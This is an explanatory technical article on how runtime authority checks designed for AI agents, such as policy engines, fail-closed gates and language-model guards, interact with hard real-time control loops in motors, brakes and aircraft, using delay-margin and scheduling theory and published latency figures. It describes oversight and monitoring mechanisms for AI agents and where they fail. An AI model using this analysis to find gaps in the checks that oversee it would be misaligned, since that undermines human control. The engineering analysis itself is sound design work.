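# AI governance and hard real-time control systems

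## Control loops with hard deadlines, and the checks that AI governance adds

A control loop is a cycle that measures a physical system, computes a command, sends the command to an actuator and repeats. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, which might be an aircraft, a wheel or a motor. Most loops now run as software on a small computer, and many must deliver a correct command every few milliseconds, or every few dozen microseconds, for as long as the machine is on. AI governance ranges from company policy to law, but the part that matters for control loops is checking an AI system's actions before they take effect. The checks establish who asked for the action, whether that person or program may ask for it, and whether it breaks a written rule. Designers built most of these checks for software agents that read documents and send messages, and problems arise when the same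 kind of system moves machinery.

### One motor, one loop

The torque of an electric motor in a robot's joint depends on the current in its windings, so the innermost loop controls current. Sensors measure the current in three windings and the angle of the rotor. The software converts the three currents into a reference frame that rotates with the rotor, where a single number represents the current that produces torque. It compares that number with the commanded one and computes a voltage, commonly with a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which adds a term proportional to the present error and a term that accumulates past error. A power stage applies the voltage and holds it until the next cycle.

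A control loop's period is the fixed time between its runs. Latency is the time from a measurement until the resulting command acts on the plant, and jitter is the variation in when a periodic result arrives. Every digital loop has some latency. In *From Continuous Design to Delay-Aware Discrete Synthesis*, Pozo Fortunić, Yildirim and Haddadin (2026) put the minimum delay for a motor's current loop at one and a half periods. Computation accounts for one period, and holding the voltage constant between updates adds the other half. At a period of 62.5 microseconds (µs), which is common in motor drives, the delay is about 94 µs even without any added checks.

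The loop's period depends on the motor's requirements. Pozo Fortunić and colleagues derive three lower limits on the sampling frequency, and the strictest one applies. The loop must sample fast enough to capture the rotating current in the windings. It must update its rotating reference frame often enough to keep torque ripple below a set limit. And if the total delay is to stay under two periods, the sampling frequency must be at least twelve times the bandwidth, which is roughly the highest frequency at which the current still follows its command. A joint that needs a current bandwidth of 1 kHz then needs 12,000 cycles a second, or about 83 µs per cycle. The factor of twelve depends on how much delay the designer accepts. The test bench in *A globally exponentially stable position observer for interior permanent magnet synchronous motors* (2019) ran its current loop at 10 kHz for a bandwidth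 of 1.5 kHz, a ratio below seven. In both cases, each cycle must finish within 100 µs.

### What counts as late

A deadline is the latest time at which a task may finish. *HeRTA* (2020), a work on the analysis of real-time systems, defines a task's execution time as the time it needs when it runs alone on the processor without interruption. That time varies from run to run, so an average is little help in guaranteeing a deadline. Engineers instead use the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes a hard real-time system as one in which every instance of every task must finish within its deadline, measured from when the task is triggered. A bound on one task's execution time isn't enough to guarantee this, because other tasks compete for the same processor.

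*Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) classifies tasks as hard, firm or soft according to how lateness affects the result. A late result from a hard real-time task has no value and can have catastrophic effects. A late result from a firm task also has no value, but the system does not depend on it. A late result from a soft task loses value gradually. *The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (2009) gives aircraft flight control as its example of a hard task and online media streaming as its example of a soft one.

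Writers use these terms differently. Some count firm tasks as soft, and others call them non-critical hard tasks. *Green Adaptation of Real-Time Web Services for Industrial CPS* (2024) classes feedback control as firm, because a late command is obsolete but the plant may still remain stable, and reserves "hard" for cases where an overrun could cause deaths or large financial losses. This is partly right, since many loops survive one missed command. But the point that matters for governance is the same in both usages. A control command that arrives late has failed, even if its value is correct, and for a hard real-time task that failure counts as a failure of the system.

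### Loops inside loops

A motor drive usually has several nested control loops. *Feed drive simulation for the prediction of the tool path follow up* (2010) describes the usual arrangement in machine tools. The position loop compares the tool's actual position with its target position and sets a target speed. The speed loop turns that into a target current, and the current loop delivers it. Each loop relies on the one inside it to reach its target quickly and reliably, so the inner loops have to respond faster than the outer ones. On the 2019 test bench, the speed loop ran every 200 µs, half as often as the current loop, and its bandwidth was 15 Hz, a hundredth of the current loop's.

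Manufacturers publish their own figures. Nanotec's *Cycle times*, from the documentation of a motor controller, gives figures for all three loops, and Schneider Electric's *Control Loop* gives one for the current loop of an industrial drive. Beckhoff's *Recommended cycle times* instead covers how often an outside controller should send new targets to a servo drive.

Aircraft control loops are nested in the same way. The innermost loop moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft stable, a guidance loop calculates the attitude needed to follow a given path, and route planning supplies that path. Flight control is a hard real-time task because of what a missed deadline can cause. This classification does not set a specific deadline in milliseconds.

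Brakes are harder to control. A braked wheel turns more slowly than it would if it rolled freely at the car's speed. The wheel's slip is this shortfall as a fraction of the car's speed, so it is zero for a wheel that rolls freely and one for a locked wheel. Grip rises with slip up to a value of about 0.2 and then falls, so braking harder past that point reduces grip and pushes the wheel towards locking. In the brake-by-wire system that *Hybrid Rebeca* (2019) models, a central controller converts the pedal's position into a braking torque and sends it to a controller at each wheel, which releases the brake whenever slip exceeds 0.2. There may be further control loops below the anti-lock function. In the autonomous race car of *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2025), that function only sets a target for brake pressure, and nested PI controllers make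 the measured pressure follow it. A driver or driving software sits above all these loops and keeps the car on its path.

Production anti-lock brakes are mostly rule-based. Choi (2008), in *Antilock Brake System With a Continuous Wheel Slip Control*, describes the cycle: hold the brake pressure while the wheel regains speed, increase it, hold it briefly, increase it again until the wheel starts to slow sharply, release it, and repeat. By then, engineers had accumulated hundreds of tuning parameters for these rules. The road surface changes as the car moves, and if the software is slow to detect a slippery patch, the wheel slips too far for too long and the car becomes unstable. *Multi-mode Sampling Period Selection for Embedded Real Time Control* (2015) states that the stability of its anti-lock controller depends on the sampling interval, the car's speed and the slip.

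*Survey on Wheel Slip Control Design Strategies* (Pretagostini, Ferranti and colleagues, 2020) gives response times for the brake hardware, not control periods. A controller that shapes the pressure while it is still changing has to sample and correct several times within the response, so its period must be much shorter. The table's ranges for whole robots come from *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing robots that an AI agent directs.

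| System | What the time measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor drive, current loop | period | 62.5 µs | Nanotec |
| Motor drive, speed loop | period | 250 µs | Nanotec |
| Motor drive, position loop | period | 1 ms | Nanotec |
| Industrial drive, current loop | period | 62.5 or 125 µs | Schneider Electric |
| Torque, speed or position targets sent to a drive | recommended period | 0.5, 1 or 2 ms | Beckhoff |
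| Robot manipulation | typical period | 1–10 ms | Qin and colleagues |
| Robot navigation | typical period | 10–100 ms | Qin and colleagues |
| Car brake, electro-hydraulic | response of the brake | 60–100 ms | Pretagostini and colleagues |
| Car brake, conventional hydraulic | response of the brake | 200–400 ms | Pretagostini and colleagues |

### One agent action, seven checks

Before an action takes effect, an authority check tests whether the actor is allowed to take it. The check usually relies on a policy engine, which is software that evaluates a proposed action against written rules and returns a decision. For most of the history of computer security, that decision was a yes or no to a single request.

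Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that this is too little for AI agents. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send mail, but still need to be stopped from doing one after the other. Its authority also tends to pass down a chain, from a person to a planning agent to an agent that executes the plan, and no link should hold more authority than the one above it. Tallam's design therefore assigns the decision to a single "reasoning plane", which has access to the plan, the chain and the session history. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision with tools companies already have. The reasoning plane is present at seven mediation points in each action. Tallam follows one ordinary action through all seven points, an agent fetching a quarterly report to summarise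 it for a user.

1. *Plan formation.* The agent commits to a plan: fetch the report, summarise it, write the summary to a draft. The reasoning plane checks that the user's authority covers each step, and that the plan does not combine reading finance documents with writing to a folder shared outside the company. It allows the plan.
2. *Context retrieval.* Before the search runs, the data plane restricts it to finance documents that the user may read.
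3. *Tool selection.* The agent picks the tool that reads documents. The policy takes away its ability to write to outside destinations for the rest of the session, and the identity plane issues short-lived credentials to match.
4. *Argument generation.* The agent fills in which document and which fields it wants. The reasoning plane rewrites the request so that fields which identify people come back as substitute tokens.
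5. *Action commit.* The call is about to leave the system. The reasoning plane saves a checkpoint, the other planes do their part, and the call goes out. Up to this moment the system can stop the action without having to undo anything.
6. *Output return.* The report comes back, and the reasoning plane checks its content and origin before the agent uses it.
7. *Audit emission.* The system seals a record of who acted, under what authority and which rules, and what each plane did, in a form that reveals later tampering.

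Besides allowing an action, the reasoning plane has six ways to interrupt it. It can pause the agent until some condition resolves, or escalate the decision to a person or a higher authority and wait for the answer. It can narrow the agent's permissions, as at tool selection above, or modify the action, as happened to the arguments. It can defer the action until a stated condition holds, and reconsider if a time limit runs out first. It can also roll back to a checkpoint and run compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect. Tallam regards simply allowing or denying an action as limiting cases of this vocabulary. The evidence for the scheme is still mostly its internal logic. Tallam implemented the core of the policy engine but left testing the full system on live agents to later work.

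An AI agent has time for these checks. According to Tallam, a typical action takes 100 milliseconds to several seconds, mostly for running the model and waiting for tools, and the core rule evaluation adds only microseconds. But a motor drive's current-control loop runs 1,600 times in 100 milliseconds.

Even apart from speed, the outcomes fit a motor badly. Pausing, escalating and deferring assume that the situation will not change while somebody decides, but a motor keeps turning. With no new command, the last voltage stays on its windings, so withholding a command has the same effect as repeating the last one. Rolling back assumes that an action can be undone, but a car cannot undo the distance it travelled with its wheels locked. Narrowing and modifying do have natural counterparts in a control loop: limits on the operating envelope, which is the range of states and commands within which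 a controller may act, and a clamp that reduces an excessive command to its limit. Whether a clamp is still an authority check depends partly on how the term is defined, since a clamp compares a number with a bound that somebody approved earlier, regardless of who issued the command.

### Two places for the AI

How much of this matters depends on where the AI sits. It can be a planner that sends targets to a conventional loop, and the framework of Qin and colleagues is a current example. An agent decides what to do and calls packaged skills. A governance layer checks each call before the skill runs, then monitors the execution. The check before the skill runs handles a discrete request, much like the agent's request for a report, and the fast loops can keep running beneath it. Qin and colleagues tested the framework in simulation on a robot arm mounted on a mobile base. The skill calls were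 drawn at random from a list instead of coming from a live model, so the trials tested the checks more than the planner. The skills below such a planner may themselves contain trained networks, which Qin and colleagues describe as increasingly common.

The AI can also be inside the loop as a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. Walking robots are the clearest example. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) reports that controllers trained by trial and error and controllers that predict ahead with a model of the robot now dominate humanoid walking. In the paper, a network of simulated spiking neurons learned from a controller trained by trial and error and then kept a real, full-size humanoid balanced and walking in closed loop. There is no skill call to inspect here, because the network outputs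 a stream of commands that make sense only together with the robot's state at that instant. Qin and colleagues say their layer may not apply to such controllers as it stands and would have to work on the commands directly, for instance by limiting speeds or the space in which the arm may move. They consider outside governance unsuitable for servo loops faster than a millisecond.

Learned controllers run more slowly than motor drives, as far as recent humanoid work shows. In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026), the network updates once every twenty physics steps and sets target positions for 15 of the robot's 29 joints, while the rest hold fixed targets. This ratio alone doesn't give an update rate, but if each step lasted one millisecond, the network would set new targets every 20 milliseconds. That is about 300 times as long as the 62.5 µs cycle of a current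 loop, but only a fifth of the time the quickest agent action takes. Among the nested control loops, such a controller sits above the loops that drive the motors and below any planning.

### When the check itself fails

Tallam's design is fail-closed by default, meaning it blocks an action when a check crashes or times out. This is sensible for an agent that handles documents, since failing to fetch a report does little harm.

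The same rule can be dangerous when applied to a brake controller. If a wheel passes a slip of 0.2 and the check times out on the controller's command to release pressure, blocking that command keeps the wheel locked, and the driver cannot steer. If the check times out again a moment later, when the controller commands the pressure back on, blocking leaves the car with too little braking. Neither applying nor releasing pressure is safe in general, because the safe command depends on the state of the wheel, which the interrupted control loop is meant to determine. Qin and colleagues, whose framework also fails closed, acknowledge that doing so may itself cause failures in time-critical operations.

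Machines of this kind often need to be fail-operational instead, which means that they keep working after a fault, though perhaps less well. *A CAD-Based tool for fault tolerant distributed embedded systems* (2020) presents a case study of an anti-lock brake designed to degrade step by step when components fail, so that some braking control remains. A machine tool usually doesn't need this because it can stop and wait for a technician, but an aircraft in flight cannot. For loops that cannot stop, designers need to determine which checks can run before a computed command reaches the actuator, and how else to provide assurance where checks cannot run at that point.

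## Mathematical theory: what delay does to a loop, and what one more task does to its schedule

An authority check between a controller and its actuator delays the command it examines and occupies a processor that other tasks need. Engineers can use control theory to analyze the delay and scheduling theory to analyze the processor load. If they know how long the check takes, they can calculate whether the loop can tolerate it.

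### Delay as lag

Control engineers study a loop by working out what it does to a sine wave. Take the wave sin(ωt), where the frequency ω is in radians per second and one full cycle is 2π radians. A delay of τ seconds turns it into sin(ω(t − τ)), or sin(ωt − ωτ), so the wave keeps its size but lags by an angle of ωτ. The university course notes *Delay and delay margin* derive the same lag with the Laplace transform and compare it with the lag from other parts of a loop. The lag from a delay keeps growing as the frequency rises, while the lag from an ordinary component, such as a filter, levels off.

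Feedback corrects an error by pushing against it. If the push arrives half a cycle late, a lag of 180 degrees, the plant has swung to the other side and the push adds to the error. Whether the swing grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which an oscillation changes in size on one trip round the loop. In most loops the gain falls as the frequency rises, and the frequency at which it passes one is the crossover frequency. If the lag there is more than 180 degrees, the swing grows and the loop is unstable. The phase margin is the amount by which the lag at crossover falls short of 180 degrees. In *stability margins*, from the same course, an example loop crosses over at about 0.8 rad/s with a phase margin of about 45 degrees, so that much extra lag at that frequency would bring it to the edge of stability.

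An added delay reaches that edge when the crossover frequency times the delay equals the phase margin in radians. This gives the delay margin, the extra delay a stable loop can take before it becomes unstable:

delay margin = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency

Forty-five degrees is 0.785 radians. Three loops with this same phase margin but different crossover frequencies come out very differently.

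| Crossover frequency | Delay margin | Lag added by 1 ms of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 rad/s (about 1 Hz) | 131 ms | 0.3° |
| 628 rad/s (100 Hz) | 1.25 ms | 36° |
| 6,283 rad/s (1 kHz) | 0.125 ms | 360° |

So "a control loop cannot wait a millisecond" is true only of some loops. The loop that crosses over at 6 rad/s would stay stable with a delay of a hundred milliseconds, though with little margin left. With crossover at 100 Hz, a one-millisecond delay takes four-fifths of the margin, and at 1 kHz a much shorter delay makes the loop unstable.

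The motor drive with a 62.5 µs period belongs in the last row. A simplified model of a well-tuned current loop has 90 degrees of lag at crossover before any delay, so delay can add up to 90 degrees more before the loop becomes unstable. At a 1 kHz crossover, that corresponds to 250 µs. The drive's existing latency of one and a half periods, about 94 µs, uses 34 degrees. A check inside the loop would have to share the remaining 56 degrees, or 156 µs, with every other source of delay and every error in the model.

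Delay also degrades a loop's performance well before it makes the loop unstable. At the crossover frequency, a loop with phase margin φ multiplies incoming disturbances by 1 ÷ (2 sin(φ/2)). With a phase margin of 45 degrees, the factor is 1.3. A check that used up half the delay margin would leave 22.5 degrees and raise the factor to 2.6. The loop would still be stable, but at that frequency the plant would swing about twice as far as before. A designer who cares how well the machine works will therefore let checks use only a fraction of the delay margin.

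Designers can increase a loop's delay margin by making the loop less aggressive. *Delay and delay margin* works through a loop with a phase margin of about 100 degrees and a crossover at 0.5 rad/s, which tolerates an extra 3.49 seconds of delay. Multiplying the controller's gain by ten moves the crossover to 5 rad/s and cuts the phase margin to about 85 degrees, so the delay margin drops to 0.296 seconds, about a twelfth of its earlier value. A loop that can wait indefinitely for permission does little to correct errors. In another of the exercises, the loop gain never reaches one, so there is no crossover and no delay can destabilise the loop, but its gain is at most a half, so it removes only a third of a constant error.

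### Plants that diverge on their own

So far the plant has been one that stays put, or settles, when nobody commands it. An upright broom on a hand does neither. The simplest model of such a plant is

x′ = ax + u

where x is the deviation from the desired state, x′ is its rate of change, u is the command and a is a positive number. Without a command, the deviation grows in proportion to its own size. Let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation it measured τ seconds ago, so that u(t) = −k x(t − τ). The gain k has to exceed a, or the correction is weaker than the growth.

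The delay margin formula shows how much delay this loop can take. The loop gain at frequency ω is k ÷ √(ω² + a²), which equals one at the crossover frequency ω_c = √(k² − a²). The phase margin there works out as arctan(ω_c/a), so

delay margin = arctan(ω_c/a) ÷ ω_c

The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number, so the delay margin is smaller than 1/a, whatever gain the designer picks. Proportional feedback can therefore stabilise this plant only if aτ is below 1. For a = 5 per second, the limit is 200 ms, and a practical design tolerates less delay. With k = 10, the crossover is at 8.7 rad/s, the phase margin is 60 degrees and the delay margin is 121 ms. Lowering k to 6 raises the delay margin to 177 ms, but the loop fails if the plant responds to commands a sixth more weakly than the designer assumed.

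A more sophisticated controller can tolerate a longer delay, up to a limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) studies the longest delay that a linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate while also tolerating every shorter delay. Earlier work had shown that for a plant with a single real unstable mode, like this one, the limit is 2/a, or 400 ms for a = 5, and that designers can get arbitrarily close to it. The limit is lower for plants that first move the wrong way after a command. In one of the paper's examples, this effect reduces a limit of 18.5 by 0.2, in the model's time units. The exact limit is unknown for most other unstable plants, but the paper gives an algorithm that computes a delay that some controller is guaranteed to tolerate. The algorithm improves considerably on an earlier method in several of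 the examples, but by at most 2.9 percent for a plant with two real unstable modes.

The same paper notes that a stable plant has no maximum delay margin, because a controller that always outputs zero already keeps it stable. This matters for governance because a check that blocks every command makes an unstable plant run away, but not a stable one.

### Why "deny" is not a safe default

Suppose a fail-closed check blocks the command to the plant with a = 5, so that u is zero. Any deviation then grows as e^(5t), reaching 1.65 times its initial size after 0.1 s and 148 times after 1 s. An aircraft that started a tenth of a degree off its intended attitude would be nearly 15 degrees off after 1 s, if the simple model still held at that angle.

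Pausing is no better if the actuator holds the last command, as a motor drive does. Take k = 10 and let the hold begin when the deviation is x₀. The held command is −10x₀, and the deviation follows

x(t) = x₀ (2 − e^(5t))

The deviation shrinks to zero in the first 139 ms. The held command was correct when the controller computed it, but from this point it acts as a disturbance, pushing the plant past zero so that it diverges on the other side. One second after the hold began, the deviation is 146 times its original size, in the opposite direction.

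Escalating the decision to a person, or deferring it, may still let the right command through, but possibly too late to work, because real actuators have a limit, U, on how hard they can push. Once a|x| exceeds U, even the strongest possible command cannot bring the plant back. A deviation that starts at a tenth of that threshold reaches it in ln(10)/5 seconds, or 0.46 s, so a command approved after half a second no longer works. Even before then, waiting increases the size of the command needed, which makes it more likely to break whatever limit the check was there to enforce.

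All of this holds even when the check is right about who may command the plant. When it blocks a command, the plant receives either zero or the previous command instead, and nobody has checked whether that replacement is safe.

Plants of this kind are also the ones that most need automatic control. The control engineer Gunter Stein made them the subject of the IEEE Control Systems Society's first Bode Lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, in 1989. In the printed version, Stein (2003) observed that most, though not all, dangerous applications of automatic control involve unstable plants that diverge too violently for manual control. A supervisor with an approval button could not control a machine that a pilot could not fly by hand.

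Denial is safe where a is negative and the plant settles by itself. A motor at rest with its torque removed stays at rest, and one that is turning slows down through friction. Even then, somebody has to design a way to remove the torque, because withholding the next command does not remove it, and the load must not move under its own weight. If the motor holds up a robot's arm, removing its torque drops the arm unless a mechanical brake catches it.

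For some plants, the right fallback changes from one moment to the next. Under a steady brake torque, a wheel tends to settle while its slip is below the peak of grip, at about 0.2, but past the peak the same torque drives it towards locking. In effect, the number a changes sign at the peak, so no fixed "deny" or "pause" can be right for this loop. The designer must work out a fallback for each plant, and sometimes for each region of its states, before the machine runs.

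### One more task on a shared processor

A check can also do harm even when it barely delays a critical command, because control computers usually run several loops on one processor. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) gave the basic theory for such computers. Its example of a control task was pointing an antenna to follow a spacecraft.

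In their model, each task has a period T and an execution time C, and it must finish each run before its next one is due. The scheduler gives every task a fixed priority, and a task of higher priority interrupts any task of lower priority at once. Liu and Layland proved that the best fixed assignment gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods. They then asked how busy the processor may be before a deadline is at risk. The utilisation is the sum of C/T over all tasks, and m tasks are sure to meet every deadline if

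C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + C_m/T_m ≤ m(2^(1/m) − 1)

The right-hand side is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. A processor that is idle a fifth of the time may therefore be too heavily loaded to meet every deadline.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. Some sets of tasks exceed it and still meet all their deadlines, so engineers follow it with a sharper test, which Hasan, Mohan and colleagues (2016) also use in *Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems*. The test computes a task's worst-case response time R, from the moment the task is due to start until it finishes. The worst case comes when all tasks of higher priority fall due at the same moment. Then

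R = C + the sum, over each task j of higher priority, of ⌈R/T_j⌉ × C_j

The brackets round up, so ⌈R/T_j⌉ is the number of times task j starts while the slower task is unfinished. R appears on both sides, so the engineer begins with R = C, calculates the right-hand side, puts the result back in as the new R and repeats until R stops changing.

Suppose three control tasks have execution times of 0.25, 1 and 3 ms and periods of 1, 4 and 10 ms. Their utilisation is 0.80, just above the bound of 0.78, so we need the response-time test to determine whether they meet their deadlines. For the slowest task, R rises from 3 to 4.75, 6.25 and then 6.75 ms, where it stays, so the task finishes with 3.25 ms to spare.

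Adding an authority check of 0.2 ms to every run of the fastest task makes the slowest task miss its 10 ms deadline. The values of R for the slowest task become 3, 5.35, 7.7, 8.6, 10.05 and 10.95 ms. An engineer who looked only at the fastest task's loop would approve the check, because that task now needs 0.45 ms in each millisecond and still fits easily within its period.

| Task | Execution time and period | Slowest finish, no check | Slowest finish, with check |
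|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.25 ms every 1 ms | 0.25 ms | 0.45 ms |
| Middle | 1 ms every 4 ms | 1.5 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Slow | 3 ms every 10 ms | 6.75 ms | 10.95 ms |

A check that takes 0.2 ms increases the slow task's delay by 4.2 ms, even though the slow task itself is unchanged. The check runs eleven times before the slow task can finish, which adds 2.2 ms. Because the slow task now takes longer, the other tasks also run more times before it finishes, which adds the remaining 2 ms. The longest check that this set of tasks can accommodate on every run is 0.15 ms, at which point the slow task finishes exactly on its deadline.

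Liu and Layland also analysed a scheduler that always runs the task with the nearest deadline, and proved that it meets every deadline as long as utilisation does not exceed 1. With the check, utilisation is exactly 1.00, so the tasks would just fit, but with no time left for switching between them. Liu and Layland noted that the interrupt hardware of their day used fixed priorities, and suggested using the nearest-deadline method only for slower tasks.

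Another solution is to run the slow task every 12 ms instead of every 10. It would still finish in 10.95 ms, now within its deadline. But if its loop has one and a half periods of latency, as a motor's current loop does, the change adds 3 ms of delay. At a crossover of 60 rad/s, this reduces the phase margin by about 10 degrees, which may be tolerable. Liu and Layland made a similar trade-off between scheduling and control. A task in their model may finish at any point in its period, so they warned that any loop closed through the computer must be able to tolerate at least one extra period of delay.

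A third option is to run security work at the lowest priority, in time the control tasks leave unused. Hasan and colleagues propose this for older systems whose schedules nobody may change. Their security tasks scan for intrusions, for instance by comparing files with a clean copy, and an optimiser runs them as often as the spare time allows. The control tasks keep their deadlines by construction. But a check at the lowest priority cannot be relied on to stop a command before it takes effect. If the 0.2 ms check ran this way alongside the three tasks, it could take up to 6.95 ms to finish, and by then the fast task would have sent seven commands. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this weakness, which is that an attacker can do damage between two scans or alter something that an interrupted scan has already passed. To stop a command in time, a check has to run at that command's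 priority, which delays every slower task.

### Loops that tolerate some lateness

Many control loops still work when a command is occasionally late, so one could object that all this is too strict. Engineers have made that objection precise in two ways.

A weakly hard constraint allows a task to miss at most m deadlines in any k consecutive runs. A hard real-time task is the special case in which m is zero. The values of m and k have to come from an analysis of how far the plant drifts during the worst permitted pattern of misses.

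Weakly hard constraints make room for occasional security work, but not for an authority check on every command. If the three tasks start together and a late run may continue until it finishes, the schedule with the check on every command repeats every 20 ms. The slow task alternates between missing its deadline by 0.95 ms and finishing exactly on time. It therefore misses ten deadlines in twenty runs, and would fail even if it were allowed to miss two. The tasks would still meet every deadline if the check ran on any seven of every ten runs of the fast task, but three commands in ten would then go through unexamined, which is too many for an effective gate.

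Banerjee and Hasan (2026) build on this difference in *REPOSE*, a method for fitting security work into running control loops. REPOSE acts only when a detector flags a task as possibly under attack, for instance because it has run for longer than usual. The scheduler then works out how much more delay each control task can take. It scores the quality of control as αT + βΔ, where T is the task's period, Δ is its delay, and α and β come from the physics of the plant. A higher score means worse control. If the score may not exceed J, the delay may not exceed (J − αT)/β. The scheduler allows the security work if every affected task either stays within its delay limit or is allowed one more miss in its last k runs. It then chooses between clearing the flagged task's memory, restarting the task, and doing both.

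Banerjee and Hasan tested the method on 5,000 randomly generated sets of ten tasks, with periods between 10 and 100 ms. When the processor was 80 percent busy, the security work had an overhead of 0.06 percent, compared with 29 percent when no task was allowed to miss a deadline. This overhead is roughly how often the extra work no longer fits. If no security work fits at all, the scheduler alerts an administrator and lets the control tasks continue, although their output may be unreliable. For a machine in motion, this is usually better than failing closed.

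The large difference between 0.06 and 29 percent has limited scope. The tests used synthetic tasks, and their shortest period was 160 times that of the motor drive's current loop. The one physical example was a simulation of two masses joined by a spring, where an attack began at 2 seconds and the response at 3. Clearing the memory alone left that system in an unsafe state for a long time, and returning it to its proper path also required a restart. Banerjee and Hasan also assume that the detector works and that a task keeps no data from one run to the next, so a restart loses nothing. A proportional-integral controller does keep a running sum of past errors, and restarting it without restoring that sum would disturb the plant. *REPOSE* makes room for repairs after something has gone wrong, but it does not decide whether a command is authorised.

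The other way to make the reply precise is to design the controller for the delay. If a command always takes effect some milliseconds into the period, the plant first runs on the old command and then on the new one, and a controller can take both into account. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sain, Adhikary and Dey, 2026) uses this approach to delay control tasks on purpose, because an attacker who can predict exactly when a task finishes can overwrite its command before it goes out. The controller includes the previous command in its model of the plant, and its settings are recomputed for each delay considered. This requires knowing how much delay a task can take, which a designer of authority checks also needs to know.

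In one example, a control task runs every 10 ms and needs 3 ms of processor time, alongside three other tasks. Response-time analysis shows that its start could be delayed by 6 ms without any task missing a deadline. Control quality sets a tighter limit. Sain and colleagues allowed the control cost to rise by at most 5 percent over its value without the added delay. A 6 ms delay raised it by about 7.5 percent, even with the controller redesigned for the delay. The largest delay within the limit was 3 ms.

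Deadlines alone would have allowed a 6 ms check, twice as long as the loop could tolerate under the 5 percent limit. That limit is a design choice, and a designer who accepted 8 percent could have used the full 6 ms. The result comes from simulating one controller, so other loops may not tolerate a delay of three-tenths of a period. It is still good evidence that some control loops leave time for checks. A short check of fixed duration could fit into this one if the processor also had time to run it.

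### Models and worst-case times

These calculations are only as good as two inputs, a model of the plant and a worst-case execution time for every task.

The model is never exact. If the true value of a is 7 per second rather than the 5 that the designer measured, the longest delay that proportional feedback can tolerate falls from 200 to 143 ms. The controller with k = 6 then cannot stabilise the plant even with no delay, because k must exceed a. Such errors are common, for example when a robot picks up a heavier load, an aircraft burns fuel, or a car drives from dry road onto ice. Designers keep phase margin in reserve for them, and a check that uses up this reserve leaves the loop stable in the model but fragile in use. The formulas also assume a linear plant, an assumption that fails when actuators reach their limits or tyres lose grip.

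Liu and Layland called two of their assumptions the most important and least defensible. These were that every task starts at regular intervals and that its run time is constant. Where these fail, they wrote, "None of our analytic work would remain valid." Treating the run time as a maximum fixes much of this problem, but then somebody has to establish the maximum. For the three tasks, a check that usually takes 0.1 ms and sometimes 0.2 ms has to count as 0.2 ms, so it breaks the schedule even if its average is well within the 0.15 ms limit. All the scheduling results here also assume a single processor. Moving the check to a second processor frees time on the first, but the command still has to wait for the check's answer.

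Static analysis can give a maximum execution time for a short piece of local code, such as a comparison with a fixed limit. A check that queries a policy engine on another machine spends most of its time waiting, and the wait depends on the network and that machine's other work. Unless the wait has a known upper limit, there is no number to enter in either calculation, and a hard real-time loop cannot depend on the policy engine's answer.

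## Measurements: how long authority checks take

Developers of checks for AI agents published several timings in 2026, but none is a guaranteed worst case. They are averages, percentiles, rough estimates and, in one case, the slowest of 14 trials. These figures are better for rejecting a check than for accepting one. If a check takes longer than the loop's period on average, it can't reliably finish within the cycle. If the average is shorter, the check may still be too slow on some runs.

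A 1 kHz control loop is a convenient reference. Its period is 1 ms, as in a motor drive's position loop or the fastest robot manipulation loops.

### From microseconds to seconds

The fastest checks are local, with the policy engine running on the same machine as the agent. Tallam timed the core of the five-plane design with a 32-clause policy over 20,000 iterations. The average decision took between 4.9 and 15.4 µs, depending on how many people and agents had passed the authority along. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, which announces a set of open-source packages, reports that the policy engine makes 99% of decisions in under 0.1 ms. The announcement does not describe the hardware or test method, so others cannot yet check the vendor's claim. The figure also covers only the policy engine, since a separate package handles the cryptographic identity of agents.

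Aravind (2026) timed AgentWall, a program that intercepts an agent's actions on a developer's own computer. Over 14 test calls on a Mac, a decision took 0.198 ms on average and 0.745 ms at most. Some of these decisions were to ask the user for approval, and the times don't include the wait for a response. For example, AgentWall took 0.271 ms to decide that a command with administrator rights needed approval.

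Checks take longer when they depend on another system. Tallam estimates that issuing an agent's short-lived credentials takes tens of milliseconds, and that a live check of whether the agent's computer is in a secure state takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The prototype only simulated these steps, so it provides no measured times for them.

Checks that use a language model are slower still. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model that reads each action an agent proposes and judges whether it is safe. The model has 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and took 599.9 ms per call. Two rival guards took about 900 ms. Most of the delay comes from generating the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. StepGuard's answers averaged 195.5 tokens, which works out to about 3 ms per token. Cutting the answer to a single token would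 not bring the call below 3 ms, because the model must still read the whole context first.

In *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), a classifier first checks the sequence of actions and where each value in them came from. If the result is unclear, a second layer compares sensitive values with a list of known values from trusted sources. Only cases that are still unclear go to a language-model judge, which took 1.2 seconds per call on two large graphics processors.

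In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails designed to stop a robot from carrying out harmful instructions. They ran household tasks in a simulator and separated the guardrail's time from the planner's and the simulator's. Their figures are per task, and a task includes several actions.

| Check | Statistic | Time | Periods at 1 kHz | Hardware or setting | Source |
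|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rules, five-plane prototype | mean per decision | 4.9–15.4 µs | 0.005–0.015 | none named with the results | Tallam |
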